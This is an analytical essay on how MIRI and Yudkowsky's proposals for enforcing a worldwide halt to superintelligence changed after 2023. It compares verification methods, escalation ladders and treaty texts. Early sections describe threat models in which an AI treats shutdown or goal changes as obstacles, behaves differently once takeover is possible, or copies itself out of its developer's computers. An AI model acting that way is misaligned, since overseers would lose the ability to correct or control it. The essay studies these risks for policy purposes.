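# How advocates of an enforced halt to superintelligence restated their case for enforcement after 2023

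## The 2023 proposal and what it said about force

Superintelligence is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build it. A group of researchers and campaigners argues that governments should ban its development in every country at once, and that enforcing the ban will require penalties and, as a last resort, military force between states. The group's best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has worked since 2001 on how to make superintelligence safe. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to bomb a data center that defies the ban. Over the next three years, he and MIRI restated the proposal in a book, two draft treaties and further essays.

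### Why MIRI wants a worldwide halt

The TIME article gives the reasons for a halt only briefly. MIRI's later web essay, *The Problem*, sets them out at length, starting with the claim that AI ability will not level off near the human level. The Go program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to outplaying every human in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. And an AI that can do AI research could help build a successor that could do it even better.

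Companies train AI systems to be persistent because persistence helps with long, difficult tasks. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that has no human-like desires but still works around obstacles to winning. A far more capable system acting in the world would have reason to treat attempts to switch it off or change its goal as obstacles too.

MIRI argues that developers cannot reliably choose that goal. They build a modern model with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and good scores do not show what the system is pursuing. The essay's example is natural selection, which optimised humans for passing on genes and produced creatures that like sweet and fatty food. A superintelligence with some unintended goal would still want resources and freedom from rivals. Humans use resources and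 might build a rival, so it could drive them extinct without any malice. Tests would not give much warning, because a system's behaviour while it has no chance of taking over is weak evidence of how it would behave once it has one.

A common reply is that AI systems will help solve the alignment problem, which Yudkowsky's article describes as OpenAI's plan. MIRI considers this plan unsound because it means trusting unaligned systems with the work that is supposed to make them trustworthy.

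MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. Most experts give much lower estimates. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a report from MIRI's own governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that many experts put the chance at around 10%. They argue that even this is far more risk than societies accept from nuclear power or other hazardous industries. Their case for a halt therefore does not depend on the much higher estimate from MIRI's leaders. In his 2023 article, Yudkowsky treated extinction as closer to certain.

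If superintelligence is dangerous no matter who owns it, a halt in one country mostly changes who builds it first. MIRI writes that oversight in the United States and a few allied countries "will not suffice". Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer reached the same point. These are loose guesses, but they explain why advocates of a halt keep returning to countries that never sign, since developers there could eventually catch up.

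### Why the controls fall on chips

An AI model starts as a network of numerical weights with more or less random values. A training run is the long computation that adjusts those weights, usually on thousands of chips working together, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of its arithmetic steps. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model when the TIME article appeared, took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). It was also the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP in *Data on AI Models*, a database from the nonprofit Epoch AI. Epoch AI has since put the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the growth in training compute for frontier language models at roughly fivefold a year.

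Computing on this scale is hard to hide. The largest AI data center Epoch AI knows of has computing capacity equivalent to about 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Inspectors can count chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that training data and a model's abilities are not.

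The supply chain is also narrow, with only a handful of companies worldwide fabricating the most advanced chips, packaging them, making their high-bandwidth memory or building the lithography machines that print their circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that governments could therefore track each new chip from the factory onwards or, in the worst case, stop production. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the aim of such tracking is to account for nearly all AI chips and verify that they are being used for something harmless, so that governments can be confident no dangerous project is running in secret. The paper concedes that the kind of hardware AI needs could change.

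The timing of a strike matters as much as its location. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top openly published models take up about a terabyte, and no government could easily prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Destroying a data center before a training run finishes can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but destroying it a week later may eliminate only one copy of the weights. Any plan to enforce a halt by striking data centers therefore has to act early, on evidence of what a facility is for, as the 2023 article proposes.

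### The passage in TIME

Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky called the letter better than nothing but declined to sign it because it asked for too little. His counter-proposal comes near the end of the article, in three short paragraphs of commands.

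The article first calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. It argues that if the policy starts in the United States, China has to see that the Americans are not seeking an advantage. China could not believe this if an American military program were exempt. Yudkowsky says an ideal law might exempt AI trained solely for biology, without text from the internet and without the ability to talk or plan, but he would drop this exemption if it complicated matters.

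The article also proposes that governments shut down all the large GPU clusters and training runs, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. It gives no starting figure for the cap, but says the cap has to come down over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that requires 10²⁵ FLOP today would require about 10²⁴ after two years at the slow rate and less than 3 × 10²¹ at the fast one. A fixed cap would soon permit what it was meant to forbid. If the decline went on long enough, a single consumer GPU would be sufficient, and controls on computing power would probably stop working.

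The article calls for multinational agreements to keep the prohibited work from moving abroad. If intelligence indicates that a country outside the agreements is building a GPU cluster, the article's instruction is to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Construction is the trigger, whether or not a training run has begun. The sentence containing this instruction does not specify that the cluster must be large, though the surrounding text is all about large clusters.

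The proposal's last paragraph calls on states to declare openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing an all-out nuclear war. It also calls on allies that have nuclear weapons to declare that they will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if large training runs cannot be held back otherwise. The first declaration ranks human extinction as worse than nuclear war but commits nobody to any particular act. The second is a policy of accepting nuclear risk to make large training runs less likely, and it applies well before anyone knows whether a given run would have been fatal.

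### The clarifications of 30 and 31 March

Many readers took the passage as a call for violence, and some thought it proposed nuclear attacks on countries that refused to sign. The article came up at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky responded on Twitter over the next two days, and a republished version of the TIME article includes those replies as addenda.

In his reply of 30 March, Yudkowsky defends the frankness of the original. He argues that every law ultimately rests on force, and that enforcing an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He thinks a writer who proposes such a treaty should admit these consequences so that opponents can argue they are too severe. He also distinguishes lawful force, such as a state enforcing a treaty, from unlawful force, such as a person shooting a city councillor over zoning rules, and rejects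 the latter.

On 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that the article proposed destroying the data center with conventional weapons, even if the country was a nuclear power and threatened to retaliate. He said the article accepted the risk that the other side would respond with nuclear weapons, but he still supported the taboo against using them first. His reading fits the original wording, which refers to running a risk of nuclear exchange but not to launching one.

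However, the same reply accepts a greater risk of escalation than the article, which had spoken of "some risk". Yudkowsky imagines Britain, the United States and China convinced that a large Russian GPU farm might kill everyone. He holds that they would not think it in their interest to let Russia proceed, even if Russian nuclear retaliation were certain, and that they should announce this well in advance. The worst case, in his view, is that Russia expects its threat to work while the allies intend to strike regardless. He blames that sort of lack of clarity for both world wars. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) likewise describes the force behind such a law as "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

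Yudkowsky conceded the objection that most international agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance that threatens outsiders is extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The strike supports only part of his proposal. Israel did destroy a facility in another country before it could become dangerous, but it acted alone, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

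### Seven points of comparison

A provision for the use of force must specify who may be attacked, on what grounds, who decides, which weapons may be used, what other steps must come first, what limits apply, and what risk of a wider war is acceptable. The table shows what Yudkowsky wrote on each point in March 2023.

| Point | Article of 29 March | Replies of 30 and 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be targeted | A country outside the agreement; nothing on a member that cheats | The same, including a country with nuclear weapons |
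| What triggers action | Intelligence that the country is building a GPU cluster; no minimum size | A data center "that might kill everyone on Earth" |
| Who decides | Silent | Allied countries, or "a coalition of nuclear countries"; no body or procedure |
| By what means | Airstrike | Conventional strike |
| What must be tried first | Silent | A public declaration in advance; no other required step |
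| What limits and review apply | Silent, apart from naming the data center as the target | No first use of nuclear weapons; no review |
| How much escalation is accepted | War between states and some risk of nuclear exchange | A strike even in the face of certain nuclear retaliation |

The trigger for using force is the least consistent part of the proposal. Intelligence services can observe a cluster under construction, but whether a data center might kill everyone on Earth is a judgement about future software. Informed estimates of that risk range from around 10% to more than 90% for superintelligence in general, and the risk from a single data center is even harder to estimate. Yudkowsky may have meant the phrase about killing everyone on Earth only as a description of any large cluster outside the ban. As a separate test, it would be narrower than the article's wording and much harder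 to apply.

The article gives instructions for using force without specifying who should decide or carry them out. The replies mention a coalition but do not specify whether its members vote, whether one of them may act alone, or how much evidence they need. Sanctions appear on 30 March as one of the penalties a treaty can impose, but it would be a stretch to read that as a rule that sanctions must come before bombing.

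It is unclear how much to infer from what the 2023 proposal left out. It consisted of a magazine article and some posts, and Yudkowsky said plainly that he did not expect any government to adopt it. He wanted to describe what survival would take. Nothing in the proposal rules out warnings, inspections or a vote before a strike, so a later text that requires them might reflect a change of mind, or might only spell out what he would have said in 2023 if someone had asked for a draft. His explicit commitments are a firmer baseline. He called for strikes even on countries that never signed, made no exemption for nuclear powers, and said he was willing to risk nuclear retaliation.

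## MIRI turns to policy research, January 2024 to mid-2025

In January 2024, MIRI announced that its main goal was now a worldwide halt. For most of the previous two decades it had worked on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. By late 2020 it considered the research push it began in 2017 largely a failure. In the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent extinction, and that policy and public communication would probably take priority over it.

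Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. First, AI was arriving faster than some at MIRI had expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed them, and in a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AI matched humans in every area. Second, the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him.

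Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote. She doubted that governments would pass substantial regulation within one to three years and expected more from persuading AI companies and scientific advisers. She wanted MIRI to keep doing technical research that regulators could use. Ten months later she co-wrote MIRI's main study of how to verify an AI treaty.

### Force in the strategy documents

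The update describes MIRI's policy goal as an "international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI". The halt would last until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless people. Bourgon proposed no penalties and did not mention airstrikes. He came closest to discussing enforcement when he summarised the TIME article as calling for a moratorium "enforced by an international agreement with actual teeth". He also pointed readers to the republished article, which includes Yudkowsky's clarifications and explains how the moratorium would be enforced.

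In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, published that May, MIRI said more bluntly that its objective was to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Frontier systems are the most capable ones at a given time. MIRI expected policymakers to pass and enforce strong enough laws only once they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. The strategy did not discuss what should happen to a country that refused.

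The omission of force from these two documents is only weak evidence that MIRI had changed its mind about it, because neither is a treaty proposal. Bourgon was explaining the organisation's priorities, and the communications strategy covers audiences, tone and planned projects, including a short book for general readers. The omission is still a little odd in the communications strategy, which rejects advice to be diplomatic and promises the full, unvarnished message. Yudkowsky had argued in 2023 that anyone who proposes a treaty to halt superintelligence should admit that enforcing it may kill people.

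MIRI also made a smaller request. If governments would not yet agree to a moratorium, they and the AI companies should build an "off switch": international controls on computing power sufficient to stop dangerous AI development, and a quick procedure for using them. A government could agree to this without accepting that a halt was necessary, let alone that anyone should bomb a data center. MIRI kept its larger aim, writing in its end-of-year update for 2024 that without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research, a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was extremely likely.

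### How to tell whether a country is cheating

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart completed *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in November 2024. They asked how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. They assumed that a government might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and billions more on hiding it. By their standard, good verification and enforcement would make a banned training run take more than a hundred times as long.

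They examined how inspectors could locate AI chips, establish that known chips were not being used in a large training run, and confirm that a model submitted for testing was the one in use. The table lists the main methods and estimates how soon each could be ready.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness, as of late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A register of chips, with inspectors counting them in declared data centers | Chips missing from their declared location | Under a year |
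| Joint monitoring of data center fences and exits | Chips entering or leaving | Under two years |
| Satellite images | New data centers, chip factories and power supplies, but probably not whether a data center is for AI | Under a year |
| Chips that answer timed signals from servers around the world | Each chip's rough location | Two to four years |
| Limits on data flow between small groups of chips | Whether a group could join a large training run | Existing technology with minor changes |
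| Repeating a sample of declared work in another data center | False entries in a log of what the chips did | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| A secure processor sealed in a box with each chip | What the chip is computing | One to two years to develop, about another year to make and install |
| Secure hardware for testing models | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Basic versions soon, perhaps not secure against states |

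Scher and Thiergart found the limits on data flow especially promising. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, which takes far more bandwidth than sending out a finished chatbot's text. If engineers connect 128 chips at high speed and give the group only a very slow link to the outside, it can still answer users' questions but can't help with a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any secret code. However, slow links might also rule out image and video services, and developers could find ways to train with less communication.

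Other ways of watching chips from the outside looked easier to fool. A power meter might distinguish training from ordinary use, but a government could disguise training by running it 20% slower, a minor delay for a state that badly wants the result. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could do better if they first measured a chip's power use while reviewing its code and later compared new readings with that baseline.

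Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They remained hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors can count chips in person, even though no chip can yet prove its own location. But this works only in countries that let inspectors in. The 2023 article was about a country outside the agreement, which would have no obligation to open its data centers. To monitor such a country, other governments would have to rely on satellites, spies, hacking, power grid analysis and records of where chips had gone.

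Scher and Thiergart did not want verification to depend on finding secret data centers. They thought a search might work for sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips, but a state could hide a smaller number among ordinary computers. It could also divide a large training run among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Yudkowsky's trigger for an airstrike was intelligence that a country is building a GPU cluster, and such intelligence could therefore come too late or not at all. It seemed more reliable to track each new chip as it left one of the fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart excluded enforcement from the study, so they did not discuss what governments should do after catching a violator.

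### The off switch and its alternatives

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compared the off switch with three alternatives. Barnett and Scher wrote for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, not for MIRI as a whole, and grouped about 400 research questions under the four scenarios. In the scenario they favour, governments build an off switch and later use it to begin a halt. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses its lead to control AI development everywhere. In a Light-Touch world, governments leave AI companies mostly to themselves, as they do today. Under Threat of Sabotage, rival states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them. Barnett and Scher rated the danger of each scenario as follows.

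| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements. They object to a national project because it would start an arms race and the winner would probably not know how to control what it had built. Leaving companies alone also produces a race, in which foreign governments can steal the models and terrorists may eventually get them. A halt would be difficult to arrange, delay the benefits of AI, and give somebody central control over computing power, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Barnett and Scher think a treaty with the same obligations for every country is the least dangerous way to create such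 control.

An off switch in Barnett and Scher's sense requires governments to know where the chips are and what they are doing, and to have the legal authority to close a project, as well as a way to cut the power. Governments would also need to protect model weights and training methods from theft, since a stolen model could restart the work elsewhere. They would have to settle in advance who gives the order and on what evidence, because a false alarm would be expensive and a late decision could be fatal. Barnett and Scher name the American government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible holders of this authority, whereas Yudkowsky's 2023 replies had mentioned only a coalition.

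Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages. The first responds to an emergency, such as an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's computers, and governments can skip this stage if they act before one occurs. The second is a pause of months or years. The United States might begin this alone if its lead were large enough; otherwise China would have to stop at the same time. They add that the United States may find it politically easier to force other countries to halt first. The third stage is a worldwide moratorium that could last decades, until researchers have good reason to believe that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe.

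Barnett and Scher call for collective enforcement but leave most of its content open. They ask, for example, what the escalation ladder, the sequence of increasingly severe responses to a violation, should look like. They suggest that a first alarm should lead to a more costly and more reliable check, such as an on-site inspection or a review of a data center's logs, and that governments should have private channels for calming a dispute. They think the question of how governments should respond to a violation is one for the American government, which has most of the relevant expertise. They mention sanctions as one way to bring more chips under common control, and strikes on data centers in their chapter on sabotage between rivals.

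This makes their "low" rating for war hard to assess. It may be right for a halt that every major power wants, but the risk is different if the halt has to be imposed on an unwilling country. Yudkowsky had openly accepted the risk of war in that case. Barnett and Scher could not estimate this risk without deciding what the enforcers would do.

In July 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) described the technical measures that a coordinated halt would need. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis also helped write MIRI's treaty report of November 2025.

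### *Superintelligence Strategy* and its escalation ladder

In March 2025, three people who did not want a halt published their own account of attacks on data centers, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They dismissed a voluntary moratorium as unrealistic because militaries want the same dangerous abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. "Without the threat of force," they wrote, "treaties will be reneged". Their objection applies to a ban without enforcement, and Yudkowsky had made much the same point when he defended the airstrike passage.

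Their alternative starts from how a government would react to a rival close to superintelligence. The rival may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate every other country. Either way, the government has reason to wreck the project first. Each power knows that others reason like this, so none should expect to complete a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They consider it the default situation, which needs no treaty.

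Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies read developers' workplace messages, break into employees' devices and spy on their facilities.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Attackers steal model weights, secretly degrade a training run or make GPUs fail more often. Training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the developers may not realise what has happened.
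3. **Overt sabotage.** Attackers delete code or launch cyberattacks on data centers and their power plants, without hiding the damage.
4. **Physical attack.** A state strikes the data centers or the power plants that supply them.
5. **Broader hostilities.** A state attacks many data centers at once or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and want states to develop better cyberattacks to avoid them. But the standoff depends partly on the possibility of a strike. No data center above ground can currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They also recommend building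 data centers far from cities, making the steps of the escalation ladder known in advance, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Once tensions ease, they imagine countries jointly supervising a slow process in which AI systems do AI research and eventually produce a superintelligence. They write in their summary that the measures "do not halt but stabilize progress".

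### What MIRI found unworkable

In April 2025, David Abecassis of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a response to MAIM titled *Refining MAIM*. The copy on MIRI's main website is labelled as its author's opinion and not the view of all of MIRI. Abecassis opens with Yudkowsky's sentence about destroying a rogue data center. He observes that such a threat assumes outsiders can see AI progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. He credits Hendrycks and his co-authors with recognising that states will respond when a rival pursues superintelligence, but he doubts that MAIM can restrain those states.

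Abecassis tests the idea against seven conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line that a state cannot avoid crossing on its way to the forbidden result, and other states must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The state being deterred must believe that the others are able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened loss must exceed what that state hopes to gain, and its leaders must weigh losses against gains when they decide.

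Abecassis first objects to the red line Hendrycks had suggested, which was thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks thought this research would take months to produce a superintelligence, leaving rivals time to react. Abecassis replies that the process could be much faster, and that waiting for it to begin leaves almost no margin for error. Automation also arrives gradually, and if each new model makes researchers a little more productive, no single step looks serious enough to justify an attack.

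Drawing the line at an earlier level of ability does not help much. A model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developers did not intend that. Companies cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a model more capable after training it. A foreign government faces the same uncertainties and has to rely on espionage to assess them.

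Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of attack would persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether anyone has crossed the line, but is supposed to obtain them by threatening to punish a crossing it cannot yet detect. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as facilities unconnected with dangerous AI, but he calls this a sort of blackmail, which states would have good reason to resist.

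Abecassis also expects most sabotage only to delay AI projects. Developers can return to a saved copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Missiles and drones are similarly limited when the chips are spread over many sites. In the war games he had taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample, and a war game cannot show how much damage a real weapon would do.

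A mere delay may not deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Rivals would then have to threaten to punish it by attacking other assets, which would increase the danger of general war. Abecassis concedes in MAIM's favour that cautious leaders might give up a project if they thought they would probably lose the whole investment, even if the possible prize was enormous.

Some of this also applies to the 2023 proposal, since an airstrike on one cluster only delays a country that can replace the chips. Abecassis wants to draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Other states can observe both, and a country that cannot obtain new chips cannot easily recover from losing the old ones. The world would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time. His suggestion is close to Yudkowsky's original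 trigger, the construction of a GPU cluster, and he gives a reason for it that the TIME article did not spell out.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the idea against its critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They again described the targets as AI projects that states see as imminent threats to their survival. Abecassis had objected that by the time a threat is imminent, it may be too late to respond.

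### Rival sabotage compared with an agreed ban

An attack may be the same physical act under MAIM as under a ban. In a LessWrong discussion of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, one commenter called Yudkowsky's airstrike line "not too different from the escalation ladder concept". But the rules for attacking are very different. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, presents MAIM as a forecast of what frightened governments will do. Each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. Under a ban, the members agree beforehand on what is forbidden, so a country that wants to avoid an attack can find out what it has to do.

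A ban would also bind those who enforce it. Yudkowsky had insisted on no exception for governments or militaries, and Barnett and Scher wanted the same obligations for everyone. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state can sabotage a foreign project while continuing its own, as long as its rivals tolerate that. Barnett and Scher point out that this does little to reduce the danger from AI itself. If the United States and China each became convinced that the other was not seeking military dominance, they could stop threatening each other and both rush to build superintelligence for profit.

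Rivals who depend on sabotage need each other's AI companies to be insecure enough to spy on and disrupt, yet secure enough that terrorists cannot steal the models. They also need new methods of attack as the other side fixes its weaknesses. Members of a ban, by contrast, can replace much of the spying with inspections and protect their data centers against thieves without alarming anyone. Barnett and Scher expect that a sabotage regime with enough monitoring and fewer chips on each side would come to resemble an off switch.

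The contrast is weaker for a country that never joins. It has not accepted the rule and admits no inspectors, so the members would have to rely on intelligence to judge what it is doing, as rivals would under MAIM. If they attacked, they could say that they had announced the rule in advance and given up the same technology themselves, but not that the country had agreed to the rule.

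## What the 2025 book and its website say about enforcement

MIRI's 2024 communications strategy had promised a short book for general readers. It appeared in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, and end by calling for a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would consider the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. On the book's website, he and Soares give longer answers to objections, including that some countries would refuse to stop.

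### What the book would ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to stop all development of more capable AI. The policy chapters, which the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his *Book Review* (2025), call for governments to start by moving all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs into places where observers from several treaty countries can monitor it. The TIME article had called for shutting down the large clusters. The newer plan would let some keep running, and in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people could go on using ChatGPT. They would also allow supervised medical AI if it stayed narrow enough.

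They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024 without international monitoring. They write that nobody "knows how to calculate the fatal number", so they choose a low one as the safest bet. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they explain that they would rather hamper a few people's projects with a limit that is too low than kill everyone with one that is too high. Nine of NVIDIA's H100 chips would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few private owners.

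Eight chips provide very little computing power by current standards. Even at their theoretical top speed, eight H100s would need about 40 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. But Barnett's slowest estimate is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, eight chips could do the equivalent work in about six months.

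Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban research as well, and would make it illegal to publish work on more efficient and powerful AI techniques. Otherwise, they argue, people could study existing language models and use what they learn to invent algorithms that need too little computing power for anyone to monitor. Yudkowsky had already proposed in 2023 that the cap on computing power be lowered as algorithms improved, and he now also wants to stop them from improving.

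Yudkowsky and Soares make more modest requests of political leaders. They ask heads of government to signal that they would welcome a treaty, and say that no country has to stop alone and fall behind. They ask legislators to raise the danger with their colleagues and prepare the ground for an agreement. They ask politicians who remain unconvinced to at least make it possible to stop AI development later, which is close to the off switch that MIRI had been promoting. They cite a 2025 poll in which 60% of British voters supported laws against creating superintelligence. They also say that a surprising number of elected officials have told them they see the danger but are afraid to say so publicly.

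### A nuclear power that refuses

The book's main passage on force describes an imaginary case. The United States, Britain, China and Russia have begun to take superintelligence seriously. Another nuclear power thinks their fears are childish and expects advanced AI to make everyone rich. It starts building a data center to advance AI further.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the other powers to start by explaining that the data center scares them and asking the country not to build it. The powers must also make clear that if the country builds it anyway, they will need to destroy it "by cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". They must stand by this even if the country threatens to respond with nuclear weapons, because "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". They should also invite the country to join the treaty, under which it would submit its GPUs to monitoring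 and have the same rights and duties as every other member.

The powers are supposed to say that they are acting out of terror for their own lives, not threatening the country to force it to comply. This distinction is hard to maintain, because a warning that an alliance will destroy a data center is a reason not to build one, whatever the alliance's motives. The wording may still reassure the country that the demand is limited, since an alliance that fears one building has no obvious reason to attack anything else. Abecassis had warned a few months earlier that threats against unrelated targets would amount to blackmail.

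### The website's case for force

Under the website heading *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares first answer that no country would if its leaders understood the danger. Even North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them against its enemies, because its leaders know they would not survive the war. On this view, a leader who wants to build superintelligence must have misjudged the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some state might be reckless enough to accept a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of great wealth and power, but they think the real odds are far worse.

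This admission means that their first answer depends on very high estimates of the danger. Scher and colleagues had argued that a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. But that chance might not make every government want one, since a leader who believes in a 10% risk is close to the gambler in the example. Unless world leaders come to share MIRI's near certainty, a ban would have to rely more on pressure and force.

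The second answer is pressure. Suppose that the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believed that their survival depended on nobody building a superintelligence, and announced that they would act in self-defence against any attempt. A leader who disagreed with them about AI would probably still not want to test them, as long as that leader believed they meant what they said.

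Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make cheating difficult and costly, with monitoring modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If a country is determined to continue despite international pressure, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required". They call this "not ideal", and say governments should make every effort to announce in advance that they would use force, so that nobody miscalculates. In their view, saving humanity ought to justify limited military action, "or even war, if a non-compliant nation chooses to escalate".

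Finally, they cite precedents. The world has gone eighty years since the first atomic bomb without a large-scale nuclear war, and they suggest that eighty years without superintelligence might be long enough. In June 2025, the United States carried out a limited strike on Iran to disrupt its ability to make nuclear weapons.

The nuclear record supports Yudkowsky and Soares less than they imply. In the heading for this passage they claim that the method has worked before, but they describe the strike on Iran only as an attempt. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and neither did Iraq at the time of the Osirak strike, so neither case resembles the nuclear power in the book. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the website, acknowledges in a note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North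 Korea did so after signing and leaving it. The world has survived those four failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it could not survive a single failure with superintelligence.

### Changes from the 2023 wording

The table compares the two 2025 texts with what Yudkowsky had written in 2023.

| Point | TIME article and replies, 2023 | Book, 2025 | Website, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be targeted | A country outside the agreement, even a nuclear power | A nuclear power outside the treaty | Any country that presses ahead |
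| What triggers action | Intelligence that the country is building a GPU cluster | A data center for advancing AI, built despite warnings | Determination to continue under international pressure |
| Who decides | A coalition; no procedure | "The other powers"; no procedure | Signatory nations; no procedure |
| By what means | Conventional airstrike | Cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike | Military force, of no stated kind |
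| What must be tried first | A public declaration | A request, a warning and an offer of equal membership | International pressure and clear notice that force would follow |
| What limits and review apply | Data center as target; no first use of nuclear weapons; no review | Data center as target; conventional weapons; no review | "Limited" action at first; no review |
| How much escalation is accepted | A strike even if nuclear retaliation is certain | A strike despite threats of nuclear retaliation | War, if the other side escalates |

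The clearest addition is diplomacy before a strike. In 2023 Yudkowsky asked only for a public declaration. He and Soares now say the powers should first talk to the country they might strike, and they give that country an honourable way to back down. They also name two ways to attack that might kill nobody.

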